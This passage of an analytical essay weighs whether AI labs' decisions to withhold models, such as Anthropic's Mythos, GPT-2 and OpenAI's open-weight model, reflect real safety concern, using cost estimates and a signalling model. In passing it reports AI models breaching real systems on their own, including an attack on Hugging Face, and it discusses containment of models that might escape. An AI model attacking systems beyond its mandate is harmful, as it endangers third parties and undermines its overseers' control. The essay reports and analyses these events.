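The cost of a shrinking lead therefore belongs in R. It could be large, because customers can switch quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed commitments to pay for computing power while its customers can leave at any time. But a lab that keeps a model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments. Withholding the model also stops rivals from distilling it, which means training a cheaper model on its answers. An outsider should therefore count both the market lead a lab may lose by holding back and the technological lead it may gain.

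### The Mythos hold-back

Critics of Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos in spring 2026 effectively place the company in the bottom row of the table.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October post that the company first had models of this class in February, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. In late March, a data leak exposed draft announcements of the model. In the drafts, Anthropic said that training was complete and described a new tier of model, larger and more expensive than Opus, its best until then, according to Fortune (2026). On April 7, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations through an invitation-only program, Project Glasswing, which Fortune (2026) described as restricted to defensive cybersecurity work. Everyone else waited until June 9 for Fable 5, a version with safeguards.

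The official reason was that Mythos was too good at breaking into computers. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing was meant to let the companies that maintain such software fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners. Anthropic said at the time that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Later tests gave the worry some support. Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

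The partners' list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Anthropic also promised partners $100 million in credits for using the model. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 when it came out in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Axios noted that this was double the price of Opus. The partners' list price was therefore about five times that of Opus.

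The credits were a real expense, but not a large one for Anthropic. In April its revenue run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $30 billion. At that pace, it took in $100 million in a little over a day.

### The case that Anthropic was short of chips

The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Anthropic was short of computing power, as OpenAI also told its investors.

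Other evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources or rivals. Anthropic's annualized sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and its servers could not keep up with demand. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that Claude had become less reliable for customers as a result. By late April, Anthropic had had a series of outages and had capped usage at peak hours, according to Fortune (2026).

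The leaked drafts are better evidence still, because Anthropic wrote them before anyone had questioned why it was withholding the model. In them, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", as The Decoder reported. It also warned that models like Mythos would let attackers outpace defenders. So Anthropic had both cost and safety in mind from the start, and the drafts don't show whether either reason would have been enough on its own.

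Stratechery added two commercial motives to the shortage. Many subscribers pay a flat fee, so they would have used Mythos heavily without paying more. A restricted model is also harder to distill, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A lab that cared only about profit, was short of chips and had competitors copying its work might well have sold its best model to a few dozen rich and trustworthy customers at a very high price, which would have looked a lot like Project Glasswing from outside.

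### Anthropic's replies

According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed giving more companies access to Mythos because of a lack of computing power, and an Anthropic spokesperson answered that "compute is not a constraint". Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies at the time, so it presumably had enough chips for those. But serving everyone would take far more chips, and the statement came within days of the outages and usage caps.

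Amodei replied that Mythos used a tiny fraction of Anthropic's computing power. This would refute the critics if it would also hold under a general release. But if he was describing usage while only selected partners had Mythos, it proves little, because any model with so few users would use a small share of the computing power, whatever the reason for restricting access.

In October Amodei went further and claimed that a general release would have been more "economically rational". Whether he is right depends on how much Mythos would have earned per hour of chip time. Mythos was priced at five times as much as Opus, so it would have earned more per hour if it needed less than five times as much chip time per token. Anthropic could then have made money by releasing it even during a chip shortage, because customers willing to pay more would have displaced some of the use of Opus. If Mythos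 needed eight times as much, every customer who switched to it would have cost Anthropic money. Amodei presumably knows the ratio, but he has a strong interest in the answer.

A better argument for Anthropic is that a shortage doesn't explain the rules it chose. A lab short of chips can leave a model out of its flat-fee subscriptions, cap how much each customer uses, and sell what remains to whoever pays most. Plenty of banks and software companies might have paid $125 per million tokens to use Mythos for ordinary programming. Anthropic turned that business away and limited the model to defensive security work. Fear of distillation could explain why it wanted customers it could trust, but not why those customers had to use the model for security.

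A chip shortage also cannot explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 generally but restricted Mythos 5 after June 9. The two are the same underlying model, so they should take about the same chip time to run, apart from whatever the safeguards add. The price of a later version is further evidence against a shortage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that version at $8 and $40, less than Fable 5 cost at its launch, yet Anthropic still offers it only to vetted defenders and life scientists. Anthropic could still have had other selfish reasons to restrict Mythos, such as fear of being blamed for an attack.

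None of this proves that the danger was decisive in April, when chips were scarcer and the model probably cost more to run. Both explanations are probably partly right. The chip shortage is enough to explain why Anthropic didn't give Mythos to its subscribers that month, but the fear of cyberattacks better explains why it refused to sell the model for general use to businesses willing to pay full price.

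### How long, and how much

Amodei dates the hold-back from February, making it four months long. This test should count less than that, because any lab would have spent some of that time on testing, and Anthropic wrote in its own drafts that the model had to become cheaper to run first. Nobody outside the company knows when Anthropic would have been ready to sell the model if it had only commercial motives. April 7 is a safer starting point, because Anthropic was already selling the model to somebody by then.

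The end of the period is doubtful too. Around the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It cited both computing power and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. After that, even a lab with no concern for safety would have hesitated to offer the model to everyone. So the choice to hold back was clearly Anthropic's own for only about three of the nine weeks between April 7 and June 9.

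A rough calculation shows how large the loss could have been over all nine weeks. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, and about $8 billion for nine of its thirteen weeks. If a general release of Mythos would have raised sales by a tenth, after subtracting the sales it took from Opus, Anthropic would have given up $800 million in sales. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of providing the service, was about 44 percent in that quarter, so the lost profit would be about $350 million.

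The tenth is only a guess, and the margin on such an expensive model may have been lower than on the others. More importantly, the calculation assumes that Anthropic could have found the extra chips at the usual cost. If all its chips were already in use, the $350 million loss could shrink to nothing or turn into a gain.

An outsider should also count any lead that Anthropic lost through the delay. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." That could be worth far more than $350 million, but its value depends on what rivals released in the meantime and how many customers chose those rivals and stayed with them.

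Sales figures from the period don't show whether holding back Mythos lost Anthropic money. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's run rate at $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May. Growth of more than half in under two months, without Mythos on general sale, might suggest that Anthropic could easily afford to wait. It also means that customers wanted much more of the older models, and that demand would have kept the chips busy.

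### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic's usage limits would be the most useful record, because customers can see them. If Anthropic relaxed its peak-hour caps well before June 9, a chip shortage was no longer delaying Mythos, and the safeguards would account for the rest of the delay. If the caps were still just as tight when Fable came out, a shortage that severe was not enough to prevent a release. There is some evidence for this second possibility. *Behold Mythos!* noted at Fable's launch that subscribers might have to pay for the model with credits after June 23, so Anthropic seems to have still been worried about the cost of serving them when it released the model.

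The dates on Anthropic's contracts for computing power would help too. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that by early June, Anthropic had arranged for up to five gigawatts from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and the use of two existing SpaceX data-center clusters. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus for the price of the SpaceX agreement, $1.25 billion a month. New capacity on the scale of the Amazon and Google deals takes years to build, so most of those chips cannot have been running by June, but the SpaceX chips could have been. If they came into use in late May, the critics' explanation fits the timing of Fable's release very well. But Anthropic's safeguards became ready at about the same time, and its engineers had apparently made the model cheaper to run, so an outsider would need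 to know which of these three changes came last.

The government's shutdown of Fable in June was close to an experiment. For more than two weeks, Anthropic had the same customers and much the same chips, but no Fable. Comparing its daily sales during the shutdown with those in the weeks afterwards would show how much Fable added and how many customers had used Opus instead. The comparison would be imperfect, because some customers may have hesitated to rely on Fable just after the government had switched it off. Run rates published months apart are far too infrequent to show the effect of the shutdown. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives a later run rate of $65 billion, which shows fast growth but doesn't reveal the interruption.

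The chips may not stay scarce. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has since committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. If that capacity grows faster than demand, Anthropic will move to the top row of the table, with chips it must pay for whether it uses them or not. Holding back a model would then cost it much more than it did in April 2026, and would be stronger evidence of its motives.

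### Two refusals that a shortage doesn't explain

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, even when they operate outside China. One of its executives told the Financial Times that the company would lose sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion by the end of that year, so losing $300 million a year would have been about 3 percent of its sales.

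A chip shortage gives a lab no reason to choose its customers by who owns them. It would do better to raise prices or tighten limits for everyone. The loss is also more clearly permanent than with Mythos, since the customers Anthropic turned away had to find another supplier rather than wait for a later release. But a shortage does reduce the loss, because Anthropic could sell the freed chip time to somebody else. If it had customers waiting, the true loss may have been a small part of the reported one.

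Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for the ban, unrelated to chips. The three labs it accused of distilling Claude are all Chinese, and a company that cared only about profit might give up $300 million to make copying harder. It might also hope to please politicians in Washington. But Anthropic's ban covers companies in every industry, and a ban on AI developers alone would have protected its models while losing less revenue. Perhaps Anthropic feared that other companies would pass Claude's answers on. The ban is better evidence of concern than the first weeks of the Mythos hold-back, but a skeptic could still plausibly attribute it to commercial motives.

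The filters that stop Claude from helping with dangerous biology cost Anthropic less, and are harder to attribute to a motive other than safety. When a request to Fable 5 looks risky, it goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the system would also reroute some legitimate scientific work. Amodei says the biology safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

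Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that at least 95 percent of Fable sessions involve no rerouting, which helps bound the direct cost. If Anthropic charges the Opus price for rerouted requests, it loses half the usual revenue on at most 5 percent of sessions. If those sessions are typical in size, the loss is no more than 2.5 percent of Fable's sales. Biology accounts for only part of that, because the filters also cover chemistry, hacking and distillation. Anthropic also saves some chip time, since Opus presumably takes less computing power to run.

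The average doesn't show how the filters affect the customers who matter most here. A law firm may never trigger the biology filter, while a drug company may trigger it every day and take all its business to a rival, including work the filter would have allowed. Anthropic has since tried to win such customers back by letting verified life scientists apply for fuller access. That reduces the revenue Anthropic loses to the filters, but it doesn't make its concern for safety less sincere, because a concerned lab has no reason to lose harmless customers.

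Even a purely commercial lab would want some filter, because a biological attack planned with its model could ruin it. Anthropic's filter is therefore evidence of concern only to the extent that it is stricter than a lab would need to protect itself. Rivals use the filter as a selling point against Anthropic, which suggests that it is a good deal stricter, although they may have misjudged the legal risk. The filter saves too few chips to justify annoying researchers, and it has evidently earned Anthropic a poor reputation among biologists. Anthropic introduced a filter on distillation requests as part of the same safeguards, and it works in the same way, but it would not deserve the same credit because it protects Anthropic's own business.

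### A lab's means and its accounts

The Mythos hold-back cost an estimated $350 million, a loss that would have bankrupted many AI startups. By Mowshowitz's reading of its finances in October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The estimated loss is less than 0.3 percent of the remaining money.

A large company would still care about losing $350 million, but it can earn the money back more easily than a small one because the benefits of restraint grow with the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before it went public. If withholding Mythos gave them enough extra confidence to raise that valuation by even 0.1%, the company gained nearly $1 billion in value, more than the estimated loss. An outsider could never detect so small a change. For a company worth $1 billion, the same percentage increase would be worth $1 million, so a $350 million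 loss would be very hard to explain as an investment in its image.

The test therefore works best when the loss is large relative to what the lab has or earns, and none of Anthropic's three refusals clearly cost it that much. The refusals may still have been sincere, because a lab concerned about safety doesn't have to choose the most expensive way to prevent harm, and good safeguards should get cheaper with practice.

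Outsiders seldom have the accounts they would need even for rough sums like these. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies must publish before they sell shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Until then, estimates of its finances rested on run rates, leaks and its suppliers' filings. With the S-1, outsiders could compare revenue with spending on computing power quarter by quarter, as Parekh (2026) did in *AI*. But they still can't tell from company-wide totals what one model would have earned, or whether the chips were busy in the second week of April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices Amodei lists were expensive, but suspects that in several cases Anthropic was forced into them by other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public.

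Labs also have reasons to describe the cost differently to different people. Amodei was answering a critic from an AI safety group when he stressed how much Anthropic had given up. Investors want to hear that safety will not cost them much, and Mowshowitz thought the S-1, published five days later, played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. An outsider should give more weight to a cost that a lab admits to people it would rather reassure, especially in a document they can sue it over. The S-1 contains at least one such admission. It discusses the trouble caused by Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' Fable data, which Mowshowitz gives as one reason sales grew more slowly that summer.

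## Second test: does the restraint last after rivals release?

A lab can withhold its best model fairly cheaply while no rival sells anything as good. Its customers may complain, but they have no better option and keep paying for the older models. Once a rival launches a comparable model, some of them leave, and each further week of restraint costs the lab more.

R, the profit a lab forgoes, is the difference between what it would earn with the new model on sale and what it earns without it. Suppose those figures are $300 million and $200 million, so R is $100 million. A rival's launch lowers both. The lab would now have to charge less for the new model and would earn $260 million, but with only older models to sell it earns $130 million, so R rises to $130 million.

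A rise of that size can make the same restraint much better evidence of concern for safety. In the chip shortage from the earlier table, R was 100 and holding back left both labs $10 million better off, so it was no evidence of concern. With R at 130, holding back costs $20 million. The commercial lab values the harm avoided at only $5 million, so it releases, while the concerned lab values it at $60 million and still holds back. The customers who leave also free up some chips, which lowers K and makes holding back cost even more.

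But R doesn't always rise. If the rival started a price war, so that the lab would earn only $200 million even with its new model, R would fall to $70 million. An outsider should check that customers are leaving before she gives a lab credit for holding out.

### When a rival makes the harm redundant

A rival's launch can also change h, the harm that a release would add to what would happen anyway. Suppose a lab withholds a model because criminals could use it to break into computers. If a rival then sells an equally good hacking tool to anyone, the criminals will use that one, and releasing the lab's model would add little harm. A sincere lab may then release its model too.

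This reasoning fails when the danger is that the lab's own model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, provides separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was of the second kind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said its own models had also breached real systems during tests, but those breaches did not reduce the harm from OpenAI's.

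The same is roughly true of much larger disasters. If a rival's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the lab's own model has an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. The second release adds 9 percentage points, nearly the 10 it would have added alone. That increase would be close to zero only if the rival's model were almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

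The table shows what the two labs do after a rival's launch has raised N to 20, in millions of dollars.

| Effect of the rival's release on the harm | h | Commercial lab's w·h | Concerned lab's w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the lab fears its own model's behavior | 100 | 5 (releases) | 60 (holds back) |
| Halves it, because the rival's model is weaker or harder to misuse | 50 | 2.5 (releases) | 30 (holds back) |
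| Removes nine tenths, because anyone can buy the same capability | 10 | 0.5 (releases) | 6 (releases) |

In the top two rows, the test works as intended. In the bottom row both labs release, so an outsider who sees a lab give up its restraint shouldn't conclude that its earlier worry was false. The concerned lab releases only when h falls below about 33, after the rival has removed about two thirds of the harm.

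In the bottom row, even a lab that cared about harm to strangers as much as its own losses, with a w of 1, would put the harm avoided at only 10 and release. If a lab still holds back, the outsider has probably got something wrong. The lab may have a business reason she doesn't know about, or it may know of a danger in its own model that the rival's doesn't have.

So before she applies the test, she needs to know which harm the lab fears and whether the rival's model gives attackers the same help the lab's model would. An open-weight model, for example, helps attackers more than a model whose owner can cut off their access. A lab that never says which harm it fears can also switch reasons when a rival launches, citing misuse when it wants to release and its own model's behavior when it wants to wait.

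### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, is the oldest well-known case, and it seems to pass the test. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced on February 14 that OpenAI would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and offered a much smaller version instead. People worried mainly about fake news and spam.

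OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. The first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on November 5 (Synced, 2019). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

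Other groups caught up during those nine months. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But none had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some were deliberately holding back. The startup Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases. OpenAI's restraint still had a point because they held back too, much as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

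It took only one group to make a full-size replica public. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had announced plans to publish his own replica in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET. After the August release, *OpenGPT-2* described how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues had replicated the full-size model at Brown University, and they put its weights online. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy.

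Once the Brown copy was available, anyone could use a model of that size to produce propaganda, but OpenAI still held back the original until November. In its final announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that AI developers would one day need precedents for handling dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This is a concern about harm to others, but the harm would come from later models, so the concern still applied after the Brown copy was released.

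OpenAI gave up almost nothing by holding GPT-2 back for the last few months. It sold no language models in 2019 and planned to give this one away, so it had no customers to lose to the Brown University researchers who had replicated it. A commercial lab that enjoyed the attention could easily have kept to the same plan. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

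OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model fit the idea of redundant harm fairly well. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although extremists could have adapted the model to write propaganda. The similar scores suggest that by November, withholding the full model would have prevented little additional harm, regardless of who had published the earlier models.

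### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and used it for research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

CSET's report on costly signals includes a case study of how companies release language models, which credits Anthropic for this delay. The report argues that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off among its competitors. Anthropic gave up the months of business, and perhaps the fame, that it could have had by going first.

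Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and once OpenAI had started one, Anthropic could no longer prevent it by staying out. Releasing Claude after that was consistent with a sincere concern for safety. But a company that cared only about profit would also have rushed to sell a chatbot after seeing ChatGPT succeed, so the release isn't evidence either way.

Any evidence has to come from the months before ChatGPT's release, and it is doubtful that Anthropic then expected to lose much by holding Claude back. Few people in 2022, even at OpenAI, expected a chatbot to become a mass product. The strength of a signal depends on what the sender expects to lose, so the fortune that Anthropic turned out to have passed up is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic may also have had no finished product to sell. If a reluctance to go first had been the only thing stopping it, it could have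 released Claude within weeks of ChatGPT, but it took three and a half months. It probably spent that time partly on safety testing and partly on building the systems that a small research company needs before it can serve customers.

Some observers thought the delay was part of a wider Anthropic policy of keeping up with the best public models but not surpassing them. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, was consistent with such a policy because it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But a company that was trying to overtake its rivals and hadn't yet succeeded would also release a weaker model.

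Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, also sat on OpenAI's board. According to press reports, Sam Altman complained to her in the autumn of 2023 that the report criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic while US regulators were investigating his company. Senior people at OpenAI discussed removing her. Instead, the board dismissed Altman on November 17. He returned within days, and Toner then left the board. The directors said they had dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with them, so the report was at most one part of the quarrel.

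The episode is still useful evidence about M, the reputation that restraint earns. Altman evidently thought an unflattering comparison in a policy report could hurt OpenAI, which suggests a flattering one was worth something to Anthropic. Toner's praise was also more credible than most, because she had ties to OpenAI and nothing obvious to gain from praising its competitor.

### The open-weight model of 2025

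On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's Chinese rival Moonshot AI published Kimi K2. The same day, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model to allow more safety tests.

A chip shortage can't explain this delay, because people run open-weight models on their own computers or rent them from other companies. K was therefore close to zero. R was also small, since OpenAI would give the model away, but it was above zero because developers who built their products on Kimi K2 in July might never switch.

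In the simple model, Kimi K2 should have sped up OpenAI's release, if it had any effect. A commercial lab would want to release before developers settled on a competitor, and a concerned lab would have less reason to wait, since anyone could now download Kimi K2 and misuse that instead. OpenAI still delayed, so something else must have mattered, such as a safety problem found late or a model that looked disappointing next to Kimi K2. Because OpenAI could never withdraw the model after releasing it, it also had a reason to do all its testing beforehand, however many rivals had released first.

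OpenAI's use of the time gives some support to the official story. When it released the model on August 5, it reported that it had deliberately trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the model might add slightly to what existing open models could do in biology, but wouldn't substantially advance it. OpenAI had thus checked how much of the potential harm other companies' models already made possible. A lab that had decided to release regardless of the result might have run the same comparison for show, but because OpenAI had released its model, outside researchers could download the models and repeat the comparison.

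The delay was short, though, and passes this test only in the sense that a rival's launch didn't immediately end it.

### Rivals during the Mythos hold-back

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had no close competitor. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos completed 82 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 75.1 percent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* observed that Anthropic had "little to lose" as long as its model outperformed its top competitors. Under this test, the early weeks of restraint are therefore weak evidence of concern for safety, whatever they cost in sales.

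The first rival with comparable hacking ability was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the best comparison. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. On six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, Mythos succeeded on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

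AISI also tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference may be luck. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos would get at least six of the nine about 18 percent of the time. Mythos also completed a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But this was a newer version of Mythos than the one AISI had tested earlier, so GPT-5.5 may have been closer to the model Anthropic withheld on April 7. Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a bank that defends its network.

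GPT-5.5 was therefore roughly comparable to Mythos, but OpenAI was restricting access too. Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies. A criminal who wanted Mythos's abilities in May could not simply buy them from OpenAI without restrictions. Anthropic would therefore still have added a good deal of harm by selling Mythos to everyone with no safeguards, so a lab concerned about safety had reason not to.

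Anthropic didn't do that on June 9 either, since Fable 5 had filters and Mythos 5 stayed restricted. Anthropic could therefore argue that its safeguards had lowered h, so it didn't need a rival's release to justify its own. Critics could answer that GPT-5.5 had raised R and pushed Anthropic to release before its customers left.

The dates are weak evidence for either side. GPT-5.5 came out after April 7, and Anthropic's restraint was clearly voluntary only until the White House stepped in around the end of that month, so Anthropic was clearly holding back by choice after the rival release for three weeks at most. Anthropic's rapid growth that spring also gives little sign that customers were leaving, although a chip shortage could have hidden any losses if other customers were waiting to take their place.

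Anthropic's continuing limits on Mythos could be more informative, but competitors haven't yet tested whether they will last. OpenAI's models caught up with Mythos and perhaps surpassed it. OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI also planned stronger safeguards for Astra, and each company's caution helps preserve the other's reason to be cautious.

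OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American labs before long. If another company published an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, Anthropic's filters would mostly inconvenience honest customers, and a lab concerned about safety might well relax them. But the rival's release would give it no reason to relax the controls that stop its own models from attacking other people's computers.

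### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some labs have written this reasoning into their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism, understandably, because it seems to let the most careless company set the standard.

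The clause is narrower than that. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It can then lower its safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

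The condition about overall risk is met, in effect, when the rival's release has already made the same harm possible. If OpenAI applied this condition honestly, it could justify weaker filters on customers' hacking requests but not weaker containment of a model that might escape. But the clause doesn't state this difference. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards in a whole "capability area", and the cybersecurity area includes protections against both malicious users and misaligned models. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition is met.

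The condition about staying ahead of the rival limits how far a lab can weaken its safeguards, but it still allows a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60 percent. This condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent. Other labs with the same clause could do likewise, leaving the industry only slightly more careful than its least careful member.

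There is still a decent argument for such a clause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a fixed standard of acceptable risk is clear and consistent but could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals take fewer precautions. If the disadvantage grows large enough, N will exceed w·h even for a concerned lab, and the lab will break an unconditional promise, so a promise with an exception may be the only kind it can keep. The exception could also discourage rivals from relaxing their precautions, because they would know that OpenAI might do the same and remove their advantage.

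A commercial lab would want the same clause, which is a drawback for outsiders trying to judge a lab's motives. When a rival launches, such a lab has a stronger motive to release, and it can cite the clause as a respectable reason. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy raises a similar difficulty, since it makes some delays depend on whether Anthropic believes it is leading the race.

OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment makes the clause easier to monitor, but a rival's careless release could still make the company more willing to approve a model without any formal change to its requirements. In every model review, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so an attentive reader might still notice the rival's influence.

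OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause. Its known changes in 2026 tightened its precautions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI took these steps in response to harm from its own models, so no rival could have made them redundant.

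The clause may change soon, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its September assessment of Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its rules for deciding which risks are acceptable don't mention rivals' safeguards, so the exception in the Preparedness Framework may be of little use where the law demands more. If OpenAI keeps the clause, its response will be most revealing when a rival gives it an excuse to relax its safeguards against a harm that isn't redundant, because OpenAI would then be choosing whether to relax them when its own policy makes that easy.

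## Third test: does the lab gain from the publicity?

When a lab announces that it is holding a model back, people may decide that the lab is careful. They may also decide that the model is unusually powerful, since the lab calls it too dangerous to release. Both beliefs can earn the lab money, so both belong in M, the reputation gain that an outsider subtracts when calculating the net cost of restraint.

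Suspicion affects the two beliefs differently. If outsiders start to think labs hold back for show, they stop crediting them with good character, and that part of M shrinks. But a bank that thinks a lab cares only about profit may still want the model it has heard so much about. It would lose interest only if it doubted the model's abilities, and a lab can supply evidence of those. Anthropic's long account of Mythos, for example, both made a faked hold-back implausible and gave future customers better reasons to want the model.

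Publicity of this kind can cover the full cost of restraint. For example, restraint might have a net cost of $20 million, but the announcement might also persuade customers to wait for the lab's next model instead of signing with a rival. If that is worth $25 million, the lab gains $5 million overall, whatever it thinks of the danger.

### How a reward spoils a good deed

In 2006 the economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modeled people who give blood, vote or donate to charity for mixed reasons. In their model, a person chooses how much to contribute, a, at a personal cost C(a), and may receive a reward of y for each unit. The direct payoff is

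(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a)

where v_a is how much the person cares about the cause and v_y is how much they care about money. Nobody else can see either one. The person also cares what others think, which adds

x·[γ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y·E(v_y | a, y)]

The two E terms are observers' estimates of the person's public spirit and greed, once they have seen the contribution and the reward. γ_a measures how much the person wants to look public-spirited, and γ_y measures how much the person wants to avoid looking greedy. The factor x is visibility, meaning how many people will hear of the deed and how long they will remember it.

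A reward gives greedy people a reason to contribute, so observers can't tell how much of a contribution comes from public spirit. Contributors then get less credit for public spirit, and this loss can be large enough that the reward reduces the total contributed. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which schoolchildren collected less money for charity when they had performance incentives.

Praise also makes a lab's motives harder to infer, because some labs want good press far more than others do and outsiders can't measure how much each lab wants it. If every lab wanted admiration equally, and everyone knew how much, observers could allow for it.

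Suppose that holding back costs a lab $50 million before any gain in reputation. Of 100 labs, 30 are concerned and value the harm avoided at $60 million. The other 70 are commercial and value it at $5 million, but 21 of them crave publicity and gain five times as much from it as the rest. The table shows what happens as the audience grows, with M in millions of dollars.

| Audience | M for most labs | M for labs that crave publicity | Labs that hold back | Chance that a lab holding back is concerned |
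|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Modest | 10 | 50 | 51 | 59% |
| Large | 50 | 250 | 100 | 30% |

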